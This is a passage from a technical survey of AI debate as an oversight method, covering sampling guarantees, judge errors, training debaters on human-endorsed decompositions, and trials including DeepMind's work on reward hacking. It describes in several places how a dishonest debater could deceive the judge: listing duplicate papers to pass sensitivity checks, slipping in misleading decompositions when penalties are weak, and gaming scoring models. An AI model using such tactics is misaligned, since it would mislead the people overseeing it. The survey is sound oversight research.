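With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, a debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. If *n* debates use independent draws, the probability that one or more of them catches it is at least 1 − (63/64)ⁿ, which reaches 95 per cent at about 190 debates.

| Sensitivity in each round | Rounds | Chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
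| 4 | 3 | 1 in 64 | about 190 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 | about 3,100 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 3.1 million |
| 99 ("all of 99") | 3 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

When sensitivity is low, the opponent can skip most of the tree. Three rounds of 99 subclaims produce 970,299 leaves, but about 190 debates are enough if each round requires only a two-thirds majority. If each round requires all 99 subclaims, drawing leaves at random is no better than going through them one by one. Extra rounds quickly reduce the advantage of low sensitivity, as the table shows.

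The limit applies to each round separately, so a debater can still make a moderately fragile argument by spreading it over several rounds. An argument with 64 essential steps has a sensitivity of 64 if the debater presents them all at once. But the debater can group the steps in fours, and then group those groups in fours, so each of the three rounds has a sensitivity of only 4. An argument with 99 essential steps wouldn't fit in three such rounds. Spreading out the steps doesn't defeat the protocol, because the opponent still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false step.

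That could exclude honest arguments too. The honest physics arguments from OpenAI's debates would have had about 60 claims or more if written out in full. If every claim was essential, that is close to the most that three rounds can hold. A fourth round would make room for 256, but reaching the same 95 per cent would then take about 765 debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating exact arguments separately, for example by requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for less precise evidence.

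The two protocols compare as follows.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who breaks the claim down | The prover | The first debater |
| What the opponent does | Gives probabilities | Tests sensitivity and draws a subclaim |
| Who chooses the next subclaim | The prover | The opponent, at random |
| What happens to a true but fragile argument | The prover may lose | The debater loses immediately |
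| Where the guarantee holds | On average over many questions | On every question |
| When honesty is the best strategy | When the prover commits first and the estimator responds | Whatever the other debater does |

Li and colleagues expect the stronger guarantee in the last row to make training more stable. The opponent in their version of debate also needs less knowledge. It only needs to understand how the subclaims support the claim, whereas in the original debate proposal it had to find the false subclaim.

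### What the proofs assume about the judge

An honest debater who meets the conditions wins every debate under Li and colleagues' protocol, so in theory a single loss in 190 debates would prove that the debater's answer was wrong.

This works only if the judge is always right at the leaves. If the judge got 1 per cent of them wrong, an honest debater would have an 85 per cent chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. It would lose about two on average, and a dishonest debater would lose about five, so they would be hard to tell apart without many more debates.

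Wrong verdicts may do even more damage during training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debaters who learn what convinces the judge from a series of verdicts. When a system is instead trained on example answers and a few of them are wrong, its error rate can eventually fall to about the fraction of wrong answers. With debate verdicts, it may never fall that far. The paper constructs problems on which the best learner makes *m* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of *m* × *k* mistakes if *k* verdicts are wrong. These are worst cases, and the paper does not measure how common they are.

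### Why better sampling won't help much

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They treat the judge and an honest opponent as one team that sees the whole tree of subclaims, chooses which leaves to look up as it goes, and can question the dishonest debater. If every decomposition in the tree has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, looking up *m* leaves improves the team's chance of distinguishing a true claim from a false one by at most *m*/*ρ*ᵈ.

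A debater can hide a lie again at every level. Any plan for looking up leaves must spend at most 1/*ρ* of the team's effort on some sensitive block at the top of the tree. Below each subclaim in that block, the plan must again neglect some sensitive block in the same way. After *d* levels, some set of false leaves that would change the answer receives at most *ρ*⁻ᵈ of the team's effort.

To be right 95 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false, the team has to look up at least 0.9 × *ρ*ᵈ leaves, where *ρ* is the sensitivity and *d* is the number of rounds. For a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, the minimum is 58 leaves, compared with the 190 that the protocol uses. For "all of 99", the minimum over three rounds is more than 870,000.

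People don't have to check all these leaves themselves. An opponent with a good model of human judgement could search the tree and show the judge only the false leaf, but the tree is usually too large to search in full.

The bound assumes that the team learns about the leaves only by looking them up. It doesn't apply to the debate about primes, where the honest debater could work out which count was wrong and needed only one verdict. Li and colleagues wonder whether a future protocol could make more use of what the opponent knows. Another way to avoid the bound would be to understand human judgement well enough to read it like a program, which they consider implausible.

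### Lies that sampling cannot find

The guarantee depends on the check for validity. The proof assumes that correcting the false answers would also correct the answer to the claim, but an invalid decomposition may contain no false answers.

In the example with duplicate papers, only four of ten papers support a view, but a dishonest debater claims that most do. It lists each of the four as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, and lists the other six once. Now 12 of the 18 entries, or two thirds, support the view. The sensitivity is exactly 4, so the argument passes a limit of 4. The opponent draws one of the 12, and the judge correctly finds that it supports the view. The dishonest debater wins every time, whether there are 190 debates or 190,000.

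If the debater had listed each of the four papers only twice, the sensitivity would have been 8 and the debater would have failed the test. A limit on sensitivity can therefore encourage a dishonest debater to add more duplicates, because a larger false majority looks more robust. Only a checker who notices the duplicates can stop this.

| The argument | Valid? | Sensitivity | What stops the lie |
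|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 18 entries support a view, but four papers account for all 12 | No | 4 | The validity check |
| None of 99 ranges contains a factor, but one does | Yes | 99 | The sensitivity test |
| 66 of 99 papers support a view, but the debater is wrong about 17 of them | Yes | 3.9 | Repeated sampling |

The validity check requires someone who understands the subject, for example to see that a preprint and a journal article are the same paper, whereas a computer can calculate the sensitivity from the rule and the answers. The validity check can come before the debater answers the subclaims, but the sensitivity test has to come afterwards.

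Neither safeguard tests whether pieces of evidence are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a debater can make a fragile argument stable by supporting each claim with a majority vote over many pieces of evidence, if the errors in that evidence are independent. If three pieces of evidence each have a 10 per cent chance of being misleading, the majority is misleading 2.8 per cent of the time when the errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time when all three share the same flaw. The protocol doesn't check for shared flaws, so a person would have to look for shared sources as well as duplicates. A debater can also still choose among several acceptable arguments, and Holland and colleagues point out that correct verdicts don't determine which one it chooses.

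Repeating a debate helps with unlucky draws but not with errors the checker can't recognise. A checker who doesn't realise that two entries are the same paper will probably miss the duplicate in all 190 debates.

If the checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of valid decompositions, an honest debater fails the check in about 14 per cent of three-round debates. That is about nine times the minimum chance, 1 in 64, that sampling catches a lie. Counting rejections and lost leaves together would hide most of the evidence from sampling, so anyone running such debates would need to record them separately.

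## Training debaters on decompositions people endorse

A checker can reject a bad decomposition only after a debater has proposed it, but training could make debaters less likely to propose bad ones. Debaters would train on endorsed decompositions, meaning ones that people wrote themselves or looked at and accepted as valid.

A debater could imitate these decompositions, or people could fix the form of every decomposition in advance. People could also judge a sample of decompositions. A second model would then learn to predict their verdicts, and its scores would become part of the debater's reward.

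| Method | What people provide | What training optimises | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Decompositions to copy | The chance of writing what a person would write | A near copy can be invalid, and people may not know a good split |
| Fixed form | A rule for splitting every claim of one kind | The answers to the subclaims | Some claims don't fit the rule |
| Scoring | Verdicts on decompositions | The verdict that a model predicts | A debater can find bad splits that score well |

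### Imitating people's decompositions

In imitation training, each example pairs a claim *x* with an endorsed decomposition *y*. Training lowers the average of −log π(*y*|*x*) over the examples, where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the debater would write *y* in response to *x*. This training doesn't use debate outcomes, so it could take place before the first debate.

The nearest precedent comes from amplification, where a person writes the subquestions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, using a hand-written algorithm in place of the person.

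One puzzle concerned a fixed shuffle of 64 items. The model had to say where a given item would be after as many as 63 repetitions of the shuffle. To find its position after 20, the algorithm asked where it would be after 10, then where an item starting from there would be after 10 more. Four processes ran in parallel:

1. The algorithm split a question, the model answered the subquestions, and the algorithm combined the answers.
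2. A second model, the human predictor, learned to imitate the algorithm's choices.
3. The predictor took over the algorithm's role and, with the first model's help, answered many more questions.
4. The first model trained on those answers, so that it learned to give them directly.

Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm that served as the "expert", depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification was a little slower and used about twice as much computation per question. Christiano and colleagues expect splitting questions to remain easier to learn than answering them on realistic tasks, although both would need many more examples.

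A debater trained by imitation would correspond to the human predictor, which had to learn to split questions. The question-answering model no longer needed the decompositions after training, but a debater always needs them because the judge sees only a small part of the argument and relies on the splits that led to that part.

The experiments therefore show that a model can learn simple decompositions efficiently. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can decompose real problems, or whether a model could learn the messier decompositions people would produce. Those decompositions will include mistakes, as the arguments in Ought's film-review experiment did.

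People might also endorse decompositions that suit amplification but not debate. Christiano and colleagues sketch how a person might compare two designs for a public transport system by comparing their usefulness, comparing their costs and looking for risks. In amplification, this split is good enough if the answers help the person at all. A debate also needs a sound aggregation rule, and there is no simple rule for weighing usefulness against cost. People who write examples for debaters would have to supply such a rule or choose a different split.

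Christiano has also argued that exact imitation works badly when the number of possible outputs is very large, as it is for text. Copying an expert exactly is usually harder than doing the expert's task, and an inexact copy may lose whatever made the original work. A robot that almost reproduces the movements for picking up a glass may still miss the glass. Decompositions can fail the same way, as in the nearly correct split of the primes that counts 11 twice. Christiano proposes combining imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns from the reward each one receives.

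### Fixing the form in advance

If people decide beforehand how questions are decomposed, the debater doesn't have to learn how to split them, and training concerns only the answers. For example, the rule might be to halve every range of numbers, or to make one subclaim for each study on an agreed list.

OpenAI tried this with book summaries. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, usually repeating the grouping step twice more to produce one summary of the whole book. People gave feedback at individual points in this tree of summaries by writing a summary themselves or choosing the better of two from the model.

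This saved people a lot of time. Reading a whole book took a person more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. On 40 popular books from 2020, more than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got 6 out of 7 from people who had read the book, and more than 15 per cent got 5. On average, the model's summaries were still clearly worse than those written by people.

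The summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes from each round carried over into the next. Some of the mistakes came from splitting the books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues asked people to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given, so they might have approved this mistake.

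A fixed split can also miss information that is spread thinly across many parts. For example, growing resentment between two characters may be a major theme of a book, but each sign of it may be too minor to include in a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues thought that a model could avoid some, but not all, of these problems by learning where to split. They left open whether learned decomposition was feasible for hard real-world tasks.

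In a debate, a fixed form would remove several of the dishonest debater's options. If every debate about a holiday had to include a subclaim about the passport, a debater couldn't win by leaving the passport out. If every range had to be cut in half, nobody could count the same prime twice. Wu and colleagues found that randomly moving the boundaries between passages changed the resulting summaries considerably, so a debater might gain something by carefully choosing even seemingly neutral boundaries.

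However, somebody has to know the right form before the debate starts. That is easy for ranges, lists and documents, but not for a claim that a program is safe. Li and colleagues' protocol specifies less in advance. The aggregator stays the same throughout, but the debaters produce the tree of subclaims as they go.

### Scoring new decompositions

Scoring decompositions is easier for people than writing them, because they only have to recognise a good one. They accept or reject decompositions, or choose the better of two, and a model is trained to predict their choices. The debater then proposes its own decompositions and receives more reward for those the model scores higher. It can therefore learn good decompositions that nobody has written down, provided the model gives them high scores.

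Wu and colleagues trained their scoring model on people's comparisons of summaries. If the model gives two summaries the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the difference *r*₁ − *r*₂ should equal the log odds that a person prefers the first. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a difference of 1 means that a person would choose the first about 73 per cent of the time.

They also tested whether comparisons were worth collecting. On short passages, a model trained on 5,000 human summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 human summaries. When they doubled both amounts, the model trained with comparisons did significantly better. Each comparison took about 1.8 minutes, while reading a passage and writing a summary took about 6.5 minutes. These results suggest training a debater by imitation first, then switching to scores once it writes reasonable decompositions.

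Comparisons work less well for decompositions than for summaries, because a decomposition is either valid or not, while one summary can be better than another without either being right or wrong. If both decompositions in a pair count something twice, a person will still prefer one of them, and the scoring model will learn to score it higher. Asking people to accept or reject each decomposition avoids this. They could also compare each proposal with a decomposition already known to be valid.

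A debater trained against a scoring model will also find ways to raise its score that people never intended. At one point, Wu and colleagues' model began a large share of its summaries by saying that some character "reflects". They attributed this to reinforcement learning making the model's writing less varied, and afterwards started each round of reinforcement learning from the latest model trained on human examples. A debater might similarly settle on one layout for all its decompositions.

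The scoring model also learns the mistakes of the people whose verdicts it is trained on. Ought's judges often failed to notice that key evidence was missing, and a model trained on their verdicts would give high scores to decompositions that leave out such evidence. Training it on more of these verdicts would not correct the problem, because the model would learn to predict the judges' mistake more accurately.

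The scoring model's training data also go out of date, as a model checker's do. In the 2018 puzzles, the human predictor needed continual updates because the answers it received kept changing as the other model improved. Wu and colleagues collected comparisons of summaries from their current best model for much the same reason. The problem is worse if the scoring model also acts as the checker during debates, because the debater has learned throughout training what that checker accepts. Separate verdicts from people would then be needed to tell whether the decompositions had improved.

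### Adding the score to the debate reward

A debater trained only on endorsement would learn to write agreeable decompositions whether or not they helped to establish the truth. The natural solution is to combine the two signals:

*total reward = R − λD*

Here *R* is the reward from the debate, *D* is the distance between the debater's decomposition and the ones people endorse, and λ is the weight on that distance. If the endorsement score runs from 0 to 1, *D* can be 1 minus the score.

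The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed an objective of this general kind in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020). It builds on an operation in which a person answers a question with access to a model *M*, which Hubinger calls Amp(*M*) in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Two copies of this person-and-model team debate each other, and the model trains on the result of the debate and on the difference between its own answers and the team's.

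The team's answer is a much broader target than a decomposition, since it may be a complete argument that includes the person's choice of subquestions, the model's answers and the person's conclusion. To supervise decompositions alone, the person would supply only the subclaims and the aggregation rule. That seems to suit debate better, because people may be able to judge how an argument's parts support its conclusion without knowing whether those parts are true.

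Hubinger lists several ways to combine the two signals:

- **Weighted sum.** The debater learns from debates and from human examples at the same time, with a fixed weight on each. The examples show it directly what to write.
- **Constraint.** The debater maximises the debate reward while its distance from the human examples stays below a limit.
- **Inside the reward.** Each debate's reward falls by λ*D*. The debater has to find better decompositions by trial and error, since the reward doesn't say what a person would have written.

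A constraint removes the need to choose λ, but it usually applies to an average. Suppose misleading decompositions score 0.2 lower than honest ones, and the limit allows an average shortfall of 0.01. The debater could then use a misleading decomposition in one debate out of 20 and honest ones in the other 19. It would use the misleading ones in the debates where they helped it most.

When the score is inside the reward, λ has to be large enough to cancel the advantage of misleading the judge. Suppose a win earns +1 and a loss earns −1. With an honest decomposition, a debater wins half the time, so its average reward is zero. With a misleading one, it wins 70 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the misleading decomposition's endorsement score is 0.2 lower, the penalty is larger by 0.2λ, which exceeds the gain of 0.4 only if λ is greater than 2.

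The same λ applies to every decomposition that people find less familiar. The table shows how many percentage points a decomposition must add to the chance of winning before it is worth using.

| λ | Score 0.1 lower | Score 0.2 lower | Score 0.4 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 5 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose an honest debater finds a valid decomposition that nobody has used before. It makes the argument easier to follow and raises the debater's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, but its score is also 0.2 lower because the scoring model wasn't trained on anything like it. Any λ that deters the misleading decomposition will deter this one too. If the honest one scored only 0.1 lower, any λ between 2 and 4 would deter the misleading decomposition but not the honest one. Better scores for unusual but valid decompositions would therefore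 help more than careful tuning of λ.

If training averages the scores across rounds, longer debates also need a larger λ. In a ten-round debate, one misleading decomposition lowers the average by only 0.02, so λ has to exceed 20. Summing the scores avoids this, but an honest debater whose decompositions are all slightly unusual is then penalised in every round, while a dishonest debater may need only one misleading decomposition and so be penalised once. Penalising just the lowest-scoring decomposition in each debate would treat both more fairly, but a single mistake by the scoring model would then determine the whole penalty.

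Wu and colleagues measured distance differently. Their reward penalized a model for drifting too far from an earlier one, usually the best model trained on human summaries. The same penalty could keep a debater close to π_E, a model trained to imitate endorsed decompositions. If the penalty has weight β and the opponent's play doesn't change, the best policy gives each decomposition *y* a probability proportional to π_E(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β), where *R*(*y*) is its average debate reward.

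Suppose π_E would write the misleading decomposition 1 per cent of the time. That decomposition still earns 0.4 on average, and all others earn zero.

| Weight on the penalty (β) | How often the trained debater uses the misleading decomposition |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 3% |

This penalty makes misleading decompositions rarer without eliminating them, and a small change in its weight can make a large difference. It depends only on how often people would write a decomposition, so a valid decomposition is penalized as much as an invalid one that people would write equally rarely. Wu and colleagues chose the weight by judging how much drift seemed reasonable.

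### Whether honesty would still win

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, objected in a comment on Hubinger's proposal that mixing the two signals might lose what makes debate attractive. The argument for debate concerns the equilibrium of a zero-sum game. If honesty is the equilibrium and training reaches it, the details of training don't matter much. But once the debaters are also trained on another signal, nothing guarantees that they will reach that equilibrium.

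Hubinger replied that the debate game stays the same, and that training could gradually reduce the weight on imitation to zero, so that the last stage is ordinary debate. But as that weight shrinks, so does the penalty for misleading decompositions, and a debater that has stopped using them may start again.

Shah also pointed out that in Hubinger's version a person stands between the model and the debate. For example, a model might advise someone playing rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. When the model recommends paper, this player chooses rock instead a third of the time. The model should therefore recommend paper 50 per cent of the time, scissors 33 per cent and rock 17 per cent, so that the player makes each move equally often. But a model that learned to imitate the player would recommend each move equally often. The player would then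 choose rock 44 per cent of the time and paper only 22 per cent, and an opponent could gain an advantage by always playing paper.

Hubinger accepted that the equilibrium might differ but wasn't very worried, because the aim was mostly to end up with amplification and because, in the long run, the model and the person-and-model team should give nearly the same answers. If they did, the equilibrium of debate would return as well. But their answers would only match this closely if the model became good enough to imitate the team almost perfectly, which Christiano doubts.

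If people supervise only the decompositions, whether the objection applies depends on how training combines the signals. A strict constraint on every decomposition removes some moves but leaves the game zero-sum. Removing moves from the dishonest debater can't hurt the honest one, so the honest debater still wins under the protocol from Li and colleagues as long as the constraint allows, at every level, a valid decomposition with low sensitivity whose subclaims the debater can answer.

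A penalty inside the reward is riskier. With λ at 2.5, a debater earns less for winning with unusual decompositions than for losing with familiar ones if the total scores differ by more than 0.8. Over ten rounds, a difference of just over 0.08 per round is enough. The debater would then earn more by giving up a true answer than by defending it in an unfamiliar way.

The penalty also stops the game from being zero-sum, because both debaters can lose points at once. Designers could make it zero-sum again by giving each debater's lost points to the other. But then a debater would gain by steering the argument towards subjects on which its opponent's good decompositions look strange.

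### Which subclaims to train on

Christiano thinks debate's main advantage over amplification is that it provides a way to choose which subquestions to train on. A large tree of subquestions may contain a mistake so deep that training never reaches it. A debater that has located its opponent's mistake can steer the debate to it every time, and is rewarded for doing so.

Supervised decompositions could weaken this advantage if the human examples come from a fixed set of questions. Christiano and colleagues noted a similar requirement in 2018, that the training questions must cover the subquestions that come up along the way as well as the questions people care about. They could arrange this from the start in their puzzles, but in a debate nobody knows beforehand where the argument will go.

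One reply is to supervise only how a debater splits a claim, so that the opponent can still choose the subclaim where it expects to find a mistake. People could also judge the decompositions that debaters produce in close or surprising debates, instead of writing examples for questions picked in advance. This would focus their time on the claims where a bad split is most likely to change the result.

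None of this helps against an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater doesn't know where to steer.

### Decomposers trained for other tasks

The best recent evidence about how training affects decompositions comes from automated claim verification. Magomere and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to split sentences into subclaims. The model first learned to imitate 13,700 decompositions from a 405-billion-parameter model. It was then trained with a reward that combined correct formatting, the accuracy of the resulting verdicts, and another model's assessment of each subclaim against a checklist of good qualities. The training used no human decompositions or human judgments of decompositions.

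The trained model averaged a macro-F1 of 71.75 per cent over six tests, compared with 69.17 per cent for the same model without the training and 71.07 per cent for the much larger teacher. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. Three of the researchers rated decompositions of 429 sentences without knowing which system had written them, and the small trained model did better than its teacher on most criteria.

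The benefits were less clear on unfamiliar material. The reward stage used sentences from biographies, and the table compares results on similar biographies with results on general-knowledge answers.

| Training | Biographies | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| Imitation only | 71.6 | 66.4 |
| Verdict accuracy only | 72.7 | 64.9 |
| Imitation, then verdict accuracy | 71.7 | 66.1 |
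| Imitation, then checklist | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| Imitation, then both | 73.2 | 67.2 |

Every kind of training improved performance on biographies but reduced it on general knowledge. Training on verdict accuracy alone caused the largest drop on general knowledge and also led the model to write fewer, coarser subclaims. This reward resembles an ordinary debate reward, since both depend only on the verdict. Adding imitation and the checklist recovered about 60 per cent of the loss, which is modest support for supervising decompositions as well as results.

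An earlier system shows that a reward based on verdicts can fail badly. It learned when to split a text from the verifier's confidence afterwards, and ended up hardly splitting at all. When Magomere and colleagues tested it on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, it recognised 94 per cent of the supported answers but only 8 per cent of the unsupported ones. Their own model recognised 61 and 50 per cent respectively.

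Imitation can also fail badly outside its training data. In *Generating Complex Question Decompositions in the Face of Distribution Shifts*, Han and Gardent (2025) trained models on three collections of questions with reference decompositions, then tested each model on all three. They counted how often a model reproduced the reference exactly.

| Test questions | Model trained on the same collection | Models trained on the other two |
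|---|---|---|
| Break | 18% | 0% and 0% |
| MuSiQue | 16% | 0% and 1% |
| 2WikiMultihop | 87% | 0% and 22% |

These figures overstate the problem, because the collections use different styles of decomposition and a valid split in the wrong style counts as a failure. But a measure of structure also became much worse. On Break, the average number of changes needed to turn a model's decomposition into the reference, on a standardised scale, rose from 0.21 to about 0.6. The score on 2WikiMultihop is high because its questions were generated from a small set of templates.

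A debater would meet this problem constantly, since each round can lead to a new kind of claim. Han and Gardent reduce the need for human examples to five per collection. Four small models each decompose every question, the same four rank the results, and a voting procedure picks the winner as training data. Models trained this way matched or beat larger ones that were shown only a few examples. However, because models choose nearly all the training examples, debaters trained this way would learn mostly from decompositions that no person has endorsed. People would have to check a sample of these decompositions to find out whether they would accept them.

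No published experiment appears to have tried imitation, scoring or a fixed form inside recursive debate. Other recent work on debate uses simpler exchanges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model gives a solution, another criticises it and the first replies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a proposer and a critic, but doesn't examine how useful their debates would be for training.

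Guan and Hou come closest to testing this. They used reinforcement learning to train a prover to break claims down, with a penalty for drifting from its starting model. The penalty has the same form as the one Wu and colleagues used, but the starting model had not been trained on endorsed decompositions, and nobody supervised the prover's decompositions. A direct test could use the same set-up but first train the starting model on decompositions that people had accepted.

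## Trials of debate training with language models

In most published debate training, debaters never break claims into subclaims. Guan and Hou's trial appears to be the only exception, and its debaters learned almost nothing. In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported better results from a simpler kind of debate, in which one model solves a problem and another criticises the solution. Neither trial supervised decompositions, but both help show what a fair test of supervision would need.

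### Guan and Hou's trial

Guan and Hou trained models for prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks claims into subclaims and an estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. In place of the human judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash checked the final subclaim several times, and the majority verdict was used.

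The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, each of which worked as follows:

1. The two models held three debates about each claim in a batch.
2. The estimator trained on labels from the judge models, which said whether each subclaim was true. Its penalty was the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the label (1 for true, 0 for false). An estimator that always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0.
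3. In every fifth iteration, the prover trained by reinforcement learning. It earned rewards for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for decompositions that led to correct answers. It also paid a penalty for drifting away from its starting model.

The estimator had labels for the subclaims, which nobody could provide for a hard question. Even so, its accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. Its Brier score avoided some of the worst values from a comparison run in which neither model learned, but it still fluctuated widely. The comparison run was hard to interpret because some of its apparently perfect scores came from debates in which the estimator had failed to give a valid probability.

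The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the starting model's. Guan and Hou concluded that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

The decompositions were poor. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the leaf was not directly related to that subclaim. The estimator put every probability near 50 per cent, although it had access to the passage.

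Subclaims that drift from the original claim can ruin the training signal even if the judge is always right. Suppose the claim is that a character left home to escape a debt. The prover supports it with the subclaim that she travelled by train, and supports that with the subclaim that the trains in the story run at night. A judge can correctly agree that the trains run at night, but that isn't evidence about the debt. If the verdict on this last subclaim settles the whole debate, the prover's reward has no connection to the answer. Guan and Hou did find that rewards were only weakly correlated with correctness, and their paper describes no aggregation rule that would have tied the subclaims to the original claim.

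In OpenAI's debates between people, the debaters understood the physics and chose decompositions that would fool a judge, whereas Guan and Hou's prover seems to have been unable to split a claim coherently. A person checking the train example would probably reject it immediately. The trial is therefore evidence that small models need help with decomposition, but it provides little evidence about whether a checker could stop a skilled and dishonest prover.

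### Is the failure structural?

Guan and Hou call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". They argue that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium even if ordinary training never reaches that equilibrium. They may well be right, but their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from simpler ones, several of which they list as limitations.

The prover had very little training, with an update every fifth iteration for 100 iterations, or about 20 updates. It barely changed, but after so few updates this is little evidence of where longer training would lead. The small change also fits badly with the claim in the paper's abstract that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator or convey no information, because a prover that stays close to its starting model has not converged on a new strategy.

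The debate trees were also shallow, the leaf verdicts were noisy, and most of the training used the smallest model. These problems would have made each other worse. A vague subclaim is harder to judge, so the estimator gets worse labels, and a badly calibrated estimator gives the prover less to learn from.

The trial did not meet the conditions of the theory either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee that an honest prover will do well, but only if its decompositions are stable (not easily upset by small errors). Guan and Hou tried to reflect this requirement by repeating the check at each leaf, and they treated coherence between claims and subclaims as a sign of stability. But repeating a check only makes the verdict at that leaf more reliable. An argument that depends on all 99 of its subclaims remains just as fragile, even if it is coherent. Guan and Hou say that their results do not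 refute prover-estimator debate.

The paper also lacks the comparison that would show whether the estimator was at fault. It describes two baselines with the same computing budget: a single model that answers directly, and an ordinary recursive debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack. It reports no accuracy for either baseline and no final accuracy for the trained debaters. If ordinary recursive debate had failed in the same way, the likely cause would have been the models or the decompositions rather than the use of probabilities.

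An earlier experiment makes the strongest version of the structural claim unlikely. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate harder questions from the same reading test. Two copies argued for different answers over two turns, and a version of GPT-4 Turbo judged them without seeing the story. The researchers first trained the model to imitate debates by people and GPT-4, then trained it through self-play on pairs of speeches for the same side of the same debate, with the judge's confidence as the reward.

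The final model won 67 per cent of its debates against other versions from the same training run, while the version trained only by imitation won 31 per cent. Over the same period, the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points. The debaters nearly doubled how much they quoted from the story, which probably explains part of the gain.

Training can therefore teach a fairly small model to debate this kind of question. But Arnesen and colleagues gave their model thousands of examples before it competed, and it never had to decompose anything. Their judge was just as accurate after one turn, when neither side had replied to the other, so rebuttals seem to have contributed little. A recursive debate can't work without replies, because the opponent has to respond to the prover's claims.

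A model's small size does not rule out learning to decompose either. Magomere and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to split single sentences well, using a larger model's examples and a reward for quality. Guan and Hou's prover, also with 8 billion parameters, had no such examples or reward, but its tasks were also harder because they involved long passages and several levels of subclaims.

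### A plan for a better trial

Guan and Hou list weak supervision of decompositions among their limitations. Nothing in the training directly penalised subclaims that were redundant, poorly grounded or only loosely related to the question. They propose to fix the problems in this order:

1. **Make the leaf verdicts reliable.** Start with leaf claims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, and go on only when repeated verdicts agree.
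2. **Collect coherent decompositions.** Have an untrained model write decompositions, measure how well each subclaim relates to its parent claim, and keep a clean subset.
3. **Train the estimator alone.** Use the subclaims from the clean subset until the estimator's probabilities improve on subclaims it has not seen.
4. **Restrict the types of subclaim.** Keep the estimator frozen, and allow the prover only a few forms, such as a quotation, a contradiction or an answer to a smaller question. Compare the results with free-form subclaims.
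5. **Train both models together.** Update the estimator many times for each update to the prover, and keep the prover's changes small.
6. **Test deception.** Only when training is stable, try deep trees and arguments with hidden flaws.

This order makes sense because each stage depends on the ones before it. An estimator can't learn from unreliable labels, and a test of hidden flaws reveals little if the prover can't write a sound argument. Guan and Hou's trial included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it did not test the problem that prover-estimator debate was designed to solve.

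The measures Guan and Hou propose for the second stage would catch drift better than deception. They would score how similar a subclaim is to its parent, or whether one follows from the other. The train example would score badly on both. But the decomposition about the banned film in Ought's experiment would probably score well, since its subclaims were about the same film, reviewer and politics as the main claim. Someone would have to read the subclaims together to notice the gap.

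The plan could test human supervision if people chose the clean subset. It currently uses the subset to train the estimator and leaves open whether to train the prover on it too. A prover trained on decompositions that people had accepted would also have to be compared with a second prover that lacked this training but had the same starting model, leaf verdicts, estimator training and number of updates. Otherwise an improvement could come from any of the plan's other changes, and the trial would again not show how much supervision helps.

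### Google DeepMind's debates about mathematics

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers studied what happens when a model trains on a weaker model's verdicts. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning high rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. The researchers used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, which let them compare the verdicts with the true answers.

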